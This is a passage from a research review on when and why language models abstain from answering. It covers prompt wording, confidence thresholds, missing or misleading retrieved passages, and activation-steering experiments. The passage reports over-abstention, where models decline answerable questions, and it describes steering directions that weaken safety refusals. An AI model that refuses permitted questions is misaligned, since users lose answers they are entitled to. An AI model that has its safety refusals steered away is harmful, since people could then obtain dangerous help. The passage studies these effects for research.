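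Both versions remained sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions answered at the 0.75 threshold from 1% to about 94% in the first version, and from about 6% to 93% in the second. When Moon replaced the thresholds with equivalent penalties, the first version answered between 32% and 42% of the questions, and this share did not fall as the penalty grew. The models seem to have learned to abstain in response to one particular sentence. The first version also chose which questions to answer no better than a copy trained on a different model's record of right and wrong answers, so it had probably learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it could answer itself.

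The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. Its score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.054 to +0.088, on a scale where always abstaining earns zero, though this was a single run on 500 questions. Terven and colleagues' 12 reinforcement-learning runs, which rewarded Qwen3-14B directly for good decisions, produced no consistent gain. According to Moon's summary of *Honesty over Accuracy*, a single model trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to it, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. A developer who knows the penalty for an error in advance may therefore do better to train for it than to state it in the prompt.

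## Missing, irrelevant or altered information

Deleting a needed fact should raise abstention because it changes the question itself, which stating a payoff does not. The size of the increase is harder to predict, because the model may know the answer from training or be able to work it out without the missing fact.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) pairs the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you?'" with a passage about the singer Tami Lynn. In the table, which extends that example, the user is assumed to have told the model to rely only on the supplied text.

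| Version | What the model receives | Right reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | A passage naming Tami Lynn as the singer | "Tami Lynn" |
| Deletion | The same passage without her name | Abstain, because the singer's name is missing |
| Irrelevant replacement | A passage about rugby headgear | Abstain, because the text has nothing to do with the song |
| Contradiction | The intact passage and another naming Anne Archer | Withhold a single answer and point out the conflict |
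| Swap | The original passage with "Anne Archer" in place of "Tami Lynn" | "Anne Archer", unless the model has some reason to distrust the text |

If the user lets the model use its own knowledge, a model that remembers the song can properly reply "Tami Lynn" in every row.

### Comparing intact and altered versions

A model that abstains on every question will also abstain on the altered ones, so the useful comparison is between its abstention rates on intact and altered versions of the same questions, under the same prompt.

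Suppose a new instruction raises abstention on the altered versions from 30% to 60%. If the rate on the intact versions stays at 10%, the model has become better at telling the two apart. If that rate also rises by 30 points, to 40%, the model has probably just become more cautious. As with the deleted answer options, it helps to use only questions the model gets right when they are intact.

### Removed and irrelevant passages

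Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*. They gave six models questions from four datasets and told them to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure. They then removed each question's passage, replaced it with one from a random question, or kept it and added a random one.

The table gives abstention rates in percent on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, calculated from the published changes.

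| Model | Intact | Passage removed | Passage replaced | Irrelevant passage added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.7 | 59.5 | 99.5 | 67.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 21.1 | 49.4 | 94.9 | 29.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 13.3 | 84.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.7 | 40.8 | 99.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 5.1 |

The last column is a control in which irrelevant text was added but the right passage was kept. This had almost no effect on four of the models, so they were evidently responding to the loss of that passage, not to the irrelevant text. The evidence is less convincing for Llama 2, which abstained 23 points more often even though the answer was still available.

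The prompt may partly explain why an irrelevant passage produced so much more abstention than no passage. When Wen and colleagues removed the passage, they also removed the instruction to use the documents, which made it more reasonable to answer from memory. But they made the same change for QASPER, a set of questions about particular computer science papers, and GPT-4o still abstained on 97.5% of answerable questions with no passage, compared with 94.3% with an irrelevant one. The type of question therefore seems to matter too. Many SQuAD questions are general knowledge, such as which pumps industrial boilers use, but a QASPER question may ask what "they" did without naming the paper, which few people could answer.

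Removing the passage reduced abstention on some unanswerable questions. GPT-4o declined 83.5% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions with the passage and 66.9% without it. The question writers designed these questions so that the passage would not answer them, so a model without the passage has less evidence that they are unanswerable. GPT-3.5 correctly declined "What is a manual application of mathematical steps?" when given a passage on complexity theory, but answered "Calculation" without one.

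### Yes/no questions

Removing the passage changed Flan-T5's abstention rate by 0.0 points on the two medical sets, PubMedQA and BioASQ, although the model looks excellent in the table above. Both sets contain only yes-or-no questions. When given an irrelevant passage, none of the six models abstained on any BioASQ question.

The instructions probably caused much of this. The BioASQ prompt told models to answer only "yes" or "no", but also to reply "Unanswerable" if unsure, which is nearly a contradiction. When Wen and colleagues removed the yes/no restriction, Flan-T5's abstention rate without a passage rose from 0% to 80% on BioASQ and 84% on PubMedQA. But GPT-3.5's rate fell from 77.7% to 48.1% on PubMedQA, so the restriction doesn't suppress abstention in every model.

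Flan-T5 could also abstain with the restriction in place. On PubMedQA, where the prompt listed "Unanswerable" among the permitted replies, it declined 91.5% of answerable questions when given an irrelevant passage. Its abstention rate of 0.0 therefore comes from one combination of model, prompt and missing passage, and doesn't mean it can't decline yes/no questions.

### Answers the model already knows

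Wen and colleagues checked a sample of BioASQ questions that GPT-3.5 had answered without a passage. They had counted all of these answers as failures to abstain, but about 90% were right. Some were probably lucky, since GPT-3.5 leaned towards "yes" and kept saying "yes" when the researchers replaced a key word with its opposite. Still, answering without the passage is clearly not always a mistake.

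In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate what the text supports from what the model can answer. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for naming Ali's country, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. By this definition, leading models at the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient.

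Prior knowledge only partly explains why models can answer correctly when a passage lacks the answer. Joren and colleagues still found many correct answers after excluding the questions a model could answer without context. A passage can help a model recall something or narrow the choices without containing the answer. Running the model without the passage is a sensible check for prior knowledge, but it won't identify every question the model could answer from partial information.

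### Medical questions with one fact missing

Machcha and colleagues, whose added abstain option is described above, also deleted facts from medical exam questions. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one most needed to find the right answer, and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then tested models on the intact and altered questions, each with and without an option to abstain. Comparing the two versions with that option shows whether deleting the fact changes how often models abstain.

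They again measured uncertainty by the size of the set of plausible answers. The method, called conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. They take questions with known answers and record the probability that the model gave each right answer.
2. They find the cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities reach. Suppose it is 10%.
3. For each new question, they collect every option with at least that probability. If the model gives four options 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, the set contains three.

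The table gives results on MedQA, one of the two question sets, for models prompted without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. Each cell shows the result for the intact version, then for the altered one.

| Model | Abstained, option offered (%) | Right, no option (%) | Average set size, no option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 → 48.9 | 54.3 → 42.8 | 3.26 → 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.1 → 21.4 | 61.1 → 47.7 | 2.89 → 3.30 |
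| Qwen3-8B | 7.6 → 13.2 | 59.5 → 47.0 | 3.06 → 3.59 |
| Phi-4 | 1.3 → 3.3 | 69.1 → 54.5 | 2.06 → 2.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 → 3.6 | 71.1 → 56.2 | 2.32 → 2.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 82.1 → 69.1 | 1.94 → 2.65 |

Deleting the fact lowered every model's accuracy by at least 11 points and made it less certain, but only the Qwen models abstained noticeably more often. For Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, the extra uncertainty mostly didn't lead to abstention. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest abstention rate on the altered questions, at 48.9%, but it also abstained on 38% of the intact ones, so the deletion accounts for only about 11 points of that rate.

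The prompt may have lowered abstention rates, because it told models that one option was correct and that they should make their "best effort" to select it. The 0% abstention rates for GPT-4.1 also call for caution. All four GPT models recorded exactly 0% in every condition, and in some of their runs every set contained every option. This looks more like a problem with reading the models' outputs than evidence that the models never abstain.

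A perfect model should not have abstained on every altered question. Human annotators checked 49 altered questions along with Qwen models' replies and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of them. The models abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11.

Machcha and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting had a negligible effect on abstention overall. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which abstained more often on both intact and altered questions. With the reasoning prompt, it abstained on 60.0% of intact questions and 71.1% of altered ones, the same 11-point gap as without it. It's also unclear how much the models reasoned, since the prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation but then told them to output only the option.

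Worked examples seem to have helped some models more than the averages suggest. With four examples, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on altered questions rose from 13.2% to 28.9%, while its rate on intact ones fell from 7.6% to 6.1%. But the two versions came with different examples. About a quarter of the examples available for the altered questions had "Abstain" as the right answer, and none of those for the intact questions did. Qwen3-8B may have learned to detect missing facts, or it may have copied the abstentions in its examples. Using the same mixed examples for both versions would help separate the two explanations.

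### Flaws of different kinds and strengths

A missing fact is only one way to make a question unanswerable. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, edited questions and passages to introduce six kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | A question about "the bat's weight", after a passage mentioning both an animal and a baseball bat |
| Contradiction | Revenue of both $10 million and $12 million |
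| Missing information | A question about the chief executive, with a passage that covers only products |
| False premise | A question about the failure of a Mars division that the company never had |
| Wrong level of detail | A question about average salary, with the salaries of two employees out of fifty |
| No factual answer | A question about which painting is more beautiful, with only their dimensions |

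The test uses 176 editing instructions at three strengths. A light edit introduces a slight doubt that a competent model should resolve, so the model should still answer. After a medium or strong edit, it should abstain. Four language models made the edits and checked one another's work, and an edit stayed in the test only if all four approved it. An expert reviewed 180 of the resulting single-passage questions and accepted 93% of them.

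Lightly edited questions stand in for intact ones here. On the single-passage test, GPT-4o abstained on 95.7% of the seriously flawed questions and 62.8% of the lightly edited ones, while o4-mini abstained on 78.5% and 17.8%. GPT-4o missed far fewer flaws, but o4-mini distinguished the two kinds of question better, with a gap of 61 percentage points compared with 33. The Claude models fell in between, abstaining on about 89% of the seriously flawed questions and 32% to 42% of the lightly edited ones.

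All the leading models had answered the original questions correctly. If Muhamed and colleagues selected those questions using the same prompt as in the test, GPT-4o's abstention rate started at zero and slight edits alone raised it to 62.8%. If they used a simpler prompt for selection, some of the rise may come from the test prompt, which lists seven codes for declining to answer. Fixed phrases of this kind sharply raised abstention in Moon's experiments.

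No model reached 50% "refusal accuracy" on questions with ten passages. This measure counts a reply as accurate only if the model both abstains and chooses the right code for the flaw, so a low score does not mean that a model rarely abstains. GPT-4o scored 39.9%, yet it declined 92.6% of all the questions in that test. Its main problems were misidentifying the flaw and declining questions it should have answered.

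Scores for individual flaws can also mislead, because a model that always used the missing-information code would score 100% on that category without distinguishing it from any other. On the single-passage test, models scored 76% to 98% on missing information, but they often used that code for other flaws too. The best score on the wrong level of detail was 31%. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

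### Retrieved passages that mislead or disagree

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the retrieved passages into the prompt. The search can miss the needed document or return an inaccurate one. Setiawan compared these cases using three small open models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and questions from two sets based on Wikipedia. Each prompt contained five passages. All five contained the answer in the supportive version, and none did in the missing version. In the misleading version, one passage contained a swapped name or number, and the other four contained no answer.

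The table gives average abstention rates in percent, calculated from the published answer rates.

| Method | Supportive | Missing | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction about abstaining | 8.3 | 93.9 | 41.8 |
| Told to abstain if information is lacking | 20.7 | 99.7 | 58.4 |
| Told to reason about this first | 21.5 | 100.0 | 62.2 |
| Compare with an answer given without passages | 66.6 | 99.9 | 86.7 |
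| Check the passages against that answer | 45.3 | 99.8 | 86.0 |

The models abstained at a high rate when the passage lacked the answer, even without an instruction to do so. The reply format may have helped, because every reply had to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain". Adding the instruction raised abstention by 12 points on supportive passages and by 6 points on passages that lacked the answer, where there was little room for improvement. The models had correctly answered almost half of the questions on supportive passages that they declined only after the instruction was added.

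The models did much worse with misleading passages. When told to abstain if information was lacking, they still answered 41.6% of those questions, and 63% of their answers repeated the planted error. Setiawan counts every answer in this condition as a failure. That seems harsh, because the prompt told the models to use only the passages, and when an error is swapped in cleanly, nothing in the passage reveals it. The models couldn't have relied much on memory either, since they got only 12% of these questions right without passages. The result does show that telling models to abstain when information is insufficient gives little protection against false information.

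The last two methods in the table run the model again without passages. One abstains if the two answers differ, and the other uses a separate model to look for passages that contradict the answer given without them. Comparing answers raised abstention by 28 points on misleading passages but by 46 points on supportive ones, so most of its apparent safety came from a general increase in abstention. Checking the passages did better, raising abstention by 28 points on misleading passages and 25 points on supportive ones. These comparisons are approximate because the supportive column includes some questions for which no clean swap was possible.

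Contradictory passages are a fairer test because the conflict is visible in the text. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction and abstained in every such task, while many other models relied on a single source. It also describes Claude as prone to abstaining when a valid answer was available, so some of that perfect score may reflect general caution.

Training on matched versions of the same question may reduce this problem. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026), the researchers trained models on versions of each question with supporting, conflicting or unsupportive passages. The models learned to abstain when the search missed the answer, and their accuracy on supported questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of models trained only to answer. Comparison runs suggest that the matched questions caused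 the improvement, rather than the extra training examples or a general habit of declining. The researchers haven't yet shown that this works when a passage is relevant but incomplete, as in the medical questions with one missing fact.

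## Evidence from inside the network

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed a prompt, counted the abstentions and inferred what had happened to the model's confidence. With an open model, they can also read and alter its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) while the model runs. Kumaran and colleagues did this in one of the four phases of their study. In the other three, they measured confidence before the model could abstain, let it abstain freely, and told it what threshold to use.

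### Confidence measured without an option to abstain

They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions like the one about the Rosenblatt Award. In the first phase, the model had to choose one of the four. The researchers recorded its token confidence and corrected it for overconfidence, using another 1,000 questions to fit the correction so that confidence best matched accuracy. In the second phase, they asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. They also warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

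In the second phase, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its first-phase confidence was by far the best predictor of which questions it declined. In a statistical model that also included each question's difficulty, the relevance of the Wikipedia text about it, and its topic and wording, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. The researchers recorded the confidence figures before they introduced the fifth option, so that option can't have distorted them.

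Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three models, but the models abstained at very different rates. All figures in the table are percentages. The columns on answered and declined questions are calculated from the published rates. The second of these is based on the assumption that each model's overall results on the questions it went on to answer were the same in both phases.

| Model | Right, no option to decline | Abstained, option offered | Right among answered | Right among declined, first phase | Confidence at which abstaining is as likely as answering |
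| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 56.6 | 69 | 60 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 27.2 | 57 | 50 | 38 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 43.8 | 71 | 59 | 68 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 82.0 | 77 | 66 | 74 |

In the first phase, the models had correctly answered half to two thirds of the questions they later declined. By the same calculation, GPT-4o declined about 63% of the questions it had answered incorrectly and 53% of those it had answered correctly. So its abstentions followed its confidence, but they caught errors only slightly better than random abstention would have. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results cover only models that responded to the prompt.

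### The abstention curve

They describe the link between confidence and abstention with a logistic curve:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(m − c)))

Here c is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, and m is the midpoint, the confidence at which the model is equally likely to abstain or answer. The number k sets how steeply abstention falls as confidence rises. GPT-4o's fitted slope was −4.87, so k is 4.87. The table gives the chance of abstaining for the reported midpoint of 0.77 and a lower one of 0.5.

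| Confidence | Midpoint 0.77 | Midpoint 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 86% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 12% |

At a confidence of 0.9, for example, k(m − c) is 4.87 × (0.77 − 0.9) = −0.63, which gives a 35% chance of abstaining. Moving the midpoint m to 0.5 cuts this to about 12% at the same confidence.

The example is only illustrative because it combines numbers from two different fits. The slope comes from a fit that uses confidence alone, which puts the midpoint at about 0.56. The midpoint of 0.77 comes from a fit that also includes question difficulty. Difficulty added almost nothing to the predictions, so including it shouldn't have moved the midpoint by 20 points, and GPT-4o's real midpoint is unclear.

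P depends only on the difference between m and c, so we can't tell from the abstention rate alone whether the threshold or the confidence has changed. GPT-4o's chance of abstaining would rise from 35% to 58% if its confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.7, or if its confidence stayed at 0.9 and the midpoint rose from 0.77 to 0.97.

### Steering Gemma's activations

Confidence might predict abstention without causing it. To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a technique called activation steering. It had five steps:

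1. They ran Gemma on a separate set of questions with the fifth option present and recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it answered.
2. They kept the questions it answered correctly and calculated a margin for each one, the probability of its best answer minus the probability of abstaining.
3. They picked 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, balanced so that no option number dominated either group.
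4. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the small-margin average from the large-margin one. The result is called a direction, a list of amounts by which to raise or lower each activation.
5. On 500 new questions, they added this direction to the activations at one layer, or subtracted it, at several strengths.

Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering. Across layers 30 to 40, the strongest subtraction raised the average rate to 66.5%, and the strongest addition lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% with the strongest subtraction to 53.7% with the strongest addition. If Gemma's results on the questions it answered under subtraction stayed the same, it got about half of the additional ones right.

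The experiment shows that this direction controls abstention in Gemma, but not that it represents confidence in an answer. The best answer had an average probability of 0.64 in the large-margin group and 0.29 in the small-margin group, but the probability of abstaining also differed, at 0.12 and 0.27 respectively. A direction that only made option 5 more or less attractive would also have separated the groups and changed the abstention rate. Kumaran and colleagues included the fifth option to capture confidence in the setting where the model uses it to decide. The direction therefore already contains part of the decision they wanted to explain.

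### What the mediation analysis can establish

They then tried to find out how steering affects abstention. A mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause among the intermediate quantities, or mediators, through which it might work. Theirs went as follows:

1. For each question and strength, they calculated how much steering had changed the margin between the best answer and abstaining. They call this first mediator confidence redistribution.
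2. They fitted one curve relating the best answer's probability to abstention without steering, and another with steering. The gap between the curves is the second mediator, which represents a change in the decision rule.
3. They estimated how far one unit of steering moved each mediator, and how far one unit of each mediator moved the log-odds of abstaining. Multiplying the two estimates gives the effect through that route.

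The effect through confidence redistribution is 0.107 × −5.15 = −0.55, which is 67% of the total effect of −0.82. The change in the rule contributed −0.22, or 26%, and an effect of −0.32 went through neither route. Effects on log-odds aren't additive, so these three numbers sum to −1.09 instead of −0.82, and the percentages are not shares of a whole.

The larger problem is that the first mediator is almost the same thing as the outcome. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than its best answer, that is, when the margin was below zero. Steering therefore can't change the decision without changing the margin, whatever else it does inside the network.

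Suppose Gemma assigns 40% probability to its best answer, 30% to the other three answers combined, and 30% to abstaining (option 5). If steering acts only on option 5 and cuts it to 10%, the best answer rises to 51% because the probabilities must still add up to 100%. Its margin over abstaining grows from 10 points to 41. The analysis would count this as a redistribution of confidence, although the relative probabilities of the four answers haven't changed. A fairer mediator would be the best answer's share of the probability given to the four answers, which stays at 57% in this example.

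### Steering with a direction built before abstention was possible

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) avoids part of this problem. Gemma 4 31B first answered a question and separately stated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

Kumaran built a steering direction by comparing activations immediately after the first answer, using the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. After Kumaran removed the part of this direction that overlapped with a similar one for token confidence, steering towards low confidence still raised abstention above its baseline of about 15%. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the rate had little room to fall. This result comes from 200 questions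 and one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

A direction can therefore change abstention even if nobody built an abstention option into it, which strengthens the causal claim. But the same study makes it less clear what "confidence" means, because across eight models, stated confidence predicted the later decision to abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran scored both predictions by AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other (guessing gives 0.5). The average gap between the abstention and correctness scores was 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for token confidence.

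Activations in Gemma 4 gave similar results. A classifier that used activations from just after the answer scored 0.94 at predicting the later decision and 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer. If so, steering along this direction is close to steering the decision itself, and a milder form of the circularity remains.

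### Instructed thresholds and 20 paraphrases

In the fourth phase of the earlier study, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to silently rate the probability that its answer was right. They instructed it to answer if that probability was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps.

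GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its first-phase confidence still predicted which questions it declined. A model that followed the rule exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passed its confidence. In the fitted model, GPT-4o was equally likely to do either when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. With 80% confidence, it had an even chance of abstaining at a threshold of only 46%, so it was far more cautious than the instruction required. DeepSeek came closest to the rule, with a figure of 76% at the same confidence.

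Even DeepSeek's decisions were only loosely tied to the threshold. By its fitted curve, the threshold would have to rise by 109 points, more than the whole scale, to raise its chance of abstaining on a given question from 20% to 80%. The figure is 86 points for GPT-4o and 46 for Gemma. Some of this looseness may arise because confidence was measured under a different prompt. A smooth rise in the average abstention rate also doesn't rule out reversals like those Moon found on individual questions.

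Kumaran and colleagues argue that the stated threshold changes the decision rule and has almost no effect on confidence, because first-phase confidence keeps its predictive power at every threshold. But they would get the same result if a stricter threshold lowered the model's confidence by a similar amount on every question.

They made a more direct comparison for the second phase, rescaling the probabilities of the four real answers to add up to 100% without the fifth option. Gemma's first-phase answer was still the most probable of the four on 77.5% of the questions it answered and 66.9% of those it declined. The second-phase prompt therefore changed how Gemma assessed the answers, as well as whether it gave one. The figure may be lower for declined questions just because they were closer calls, where a small disturbance can change which answer ranks first.

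The instruction written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about 34% above that. Kumaran and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the instruction. At a threshold of 100%, Gemma should have abstained every time, because no model can be more than 100% confident, but only 13 of the paraphrases produced abstention rates above 80%. The main fourth-phase results come from the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention, so they show how Gemma behaves with a favourable prompt.

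The wordings "if you are more than T % confident" and "should your confidence be above" the threshold mean almost the same thing. Gemma's knowledge of the answers can't explain the difference in its behavior. A simple shift in its threshold doesn't explain it either, because the stated number had little effect with the first wording. The phrasing seems to affect whether Gemma applies the rule at all.

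### Whether ambiguity, ignorance and safety share a direction

The steering experiments so far concern questions that a model might get wrong. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* compares three reasons for declining to answer, using pairs of questions that share a template and differ in one phrase.

| Reason to decline | Question to decline | Question to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
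| Ignorance | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Safety | A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock | A request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

The average activation for one side of 64 pairs was subtracted from the average for the other. This largely cancels out the shared template, leaving a direction that should mostly reflect the reason to decline. Directions built from unmatched collections of questions had weaker effects.

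The directions were tested on 128 further pairs of each kind, mainly in the small model Qwen3-4B. Adding a direction in the middle layers raised abstention on the ambiguous questions and on those about invented things. The model already declined every harmful request, so adding the safety direction couldn't raise that rate. Adding a direction also raised over-abstention for all three kinds, and subtracting one lowered abstention for all three. Random directions of the same strength had no clear effect, so disturbing the network at random doesn't explain the results.

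The rise in over-abstention suggests that adding a direction makes the model more cautious in general without helping it choose which questions to decline. A plain instruction can have the same effect. In *Dr. No* (2026), a study of steering in models that read images, telling models to abstain improved results on unanswerable questions, but accuracy on answerable ones collapsed in one test.

Some replies suggest that steering also changed which claims the model treated as true. Asked when the "Eco Tough-Guys" last had a no-hitter, Qwen3-4B at first replied that this wasn't a recognised baseball team. After the researchers subtracted the ignorance direction, its written reasoning described the team as real, and it gave a date in 2023. A lower threshold for answering would, on its own, more likely produce a guess that the model still treated as doubtful. This is only one example, though, and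 the researchers measured abstention but not accuracy.

Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 between the ambiguity and ignorance directions, 0.19 between ignorance and safety, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. The similarity between random directions in this model is typically within 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real but small. The overlap still affected behaviour. Subtracting the safety direction led the model to invent an actress for a made-up film character that it had at first said it didn't recall.

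Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap between ignorance and safety. They used 213 sets of four matched prompts, and the cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. Several differences in method could explain the gap:

- Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions are most alike. The smaller figures compare directions from the layers where steering worked best, and those layers differ between the three kinds.
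- They kept only prompts that all six models declined or answered as intended. Their directions may therefore include the model's preparation to apologise, which both kinds of refusal share. The common part of the two directions did make words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely.
- Their ignorance prompts closely resemble the unsafe ones. A request for an invented person's phone number could raise privacy concerns as well as a lack of knowledge.

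The sharing was also asymmetrical. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was about 80% to 86% accurate on ignorance, but one trained on ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety, where guessing would give 50%. Both studies found some overlap, though its true extent probably depends on the prompts and layers chosen. Steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests might therefore also make it guess more often.

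### How confidence and wording can both matter

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence drives abstention. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers it, and they cite their layer probe as further evidence. The studies measured different things, so their conclusions need not conflict. In their second phase, Kumaran and colleagues examined which questions a model declines under a fixed prompt. Ling and colleagues measured how the number of declined questions changes when the same questions are given with different prompts.

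On the curve, the prompt's wording sets the midpoint, while confidence can determine how likely a model is to decline one question compared with another. With the illustrative numbers for GPT-4o, a prompt that moved the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.77 would nearly triple abstention on questions with a confidence of 0.9. Under either prompt, the model would be most likely to decline the questions on which its confidence was lowest. Kumaran found something like this after removing the cautionary sentence from the abstention prompt. The models abstained less overall, but on average they still declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Slobodkin and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, since a model's hidden states could indicate that a question was unanswerable even though the model answered it until a hint prompted it to decline.

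A moving midpoint doesn't easily explain Moon's reversals or Gemma's response to the first wording of the threshold instruction.

Confidence measures also don't capture everything in the network that predicts abstention. In Gemma 3, first-phase activations predicted later abstention with a score of 0.77 even after Kumaran and colleagues had accounted for token and verbal confidence. They don't know what this extra signal is. It might be a better measure of confidence than those two, or a tendency to decline that has little to do with confidence.

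### Telling a moved threshold from a moved confidence

To tell whether a new wording has changed the model's confidence or its threshold for abstaining, a researcher needs to measure confidence on each question under both wordings, excluding the option to abstain. For multiple-choice questions, this could be the probability of the top answer divided by the total probability of all the real answers. The researcher can then plot abstention rate against confidence separately for each wording. If the threshold changed, the curve would shift sideways, so that abstention on questions with a confidence of 0.6 might rise from 38% to 70%. If the wording lowered confidence, the curve would stay in place, but more questions would fall at its low-confidence end. A flatter curve would suggest that the wording triggers abstention regardless of confidence.

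Measuring confidence only once, under a neutral prompt, isn't enough, because a uniform fall in confidence would look exactly like a higher midpoint.

Forcing a model to answer can partly show why its abstention rate changed. Deleting a fact should make the forced answers less accurate, while a stricter threshold for answering should not affect their accuracy. But a new wording can also make a model less sure without making it less accurate, so unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that only the threshold changed.

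With an open model, a researcher could also build a confidence direction from prompts that never mention abstaining, as Kumaran did, and measure how far the activations lie along it under each wording. If the activations barely moved along that direction while abstention rose sharply, a shift in the model's abstention threshold would be a better explanation than a drop in confidence. The 20 paraphrases given to Gemma would suit this test well because they state the same threshold in different words.
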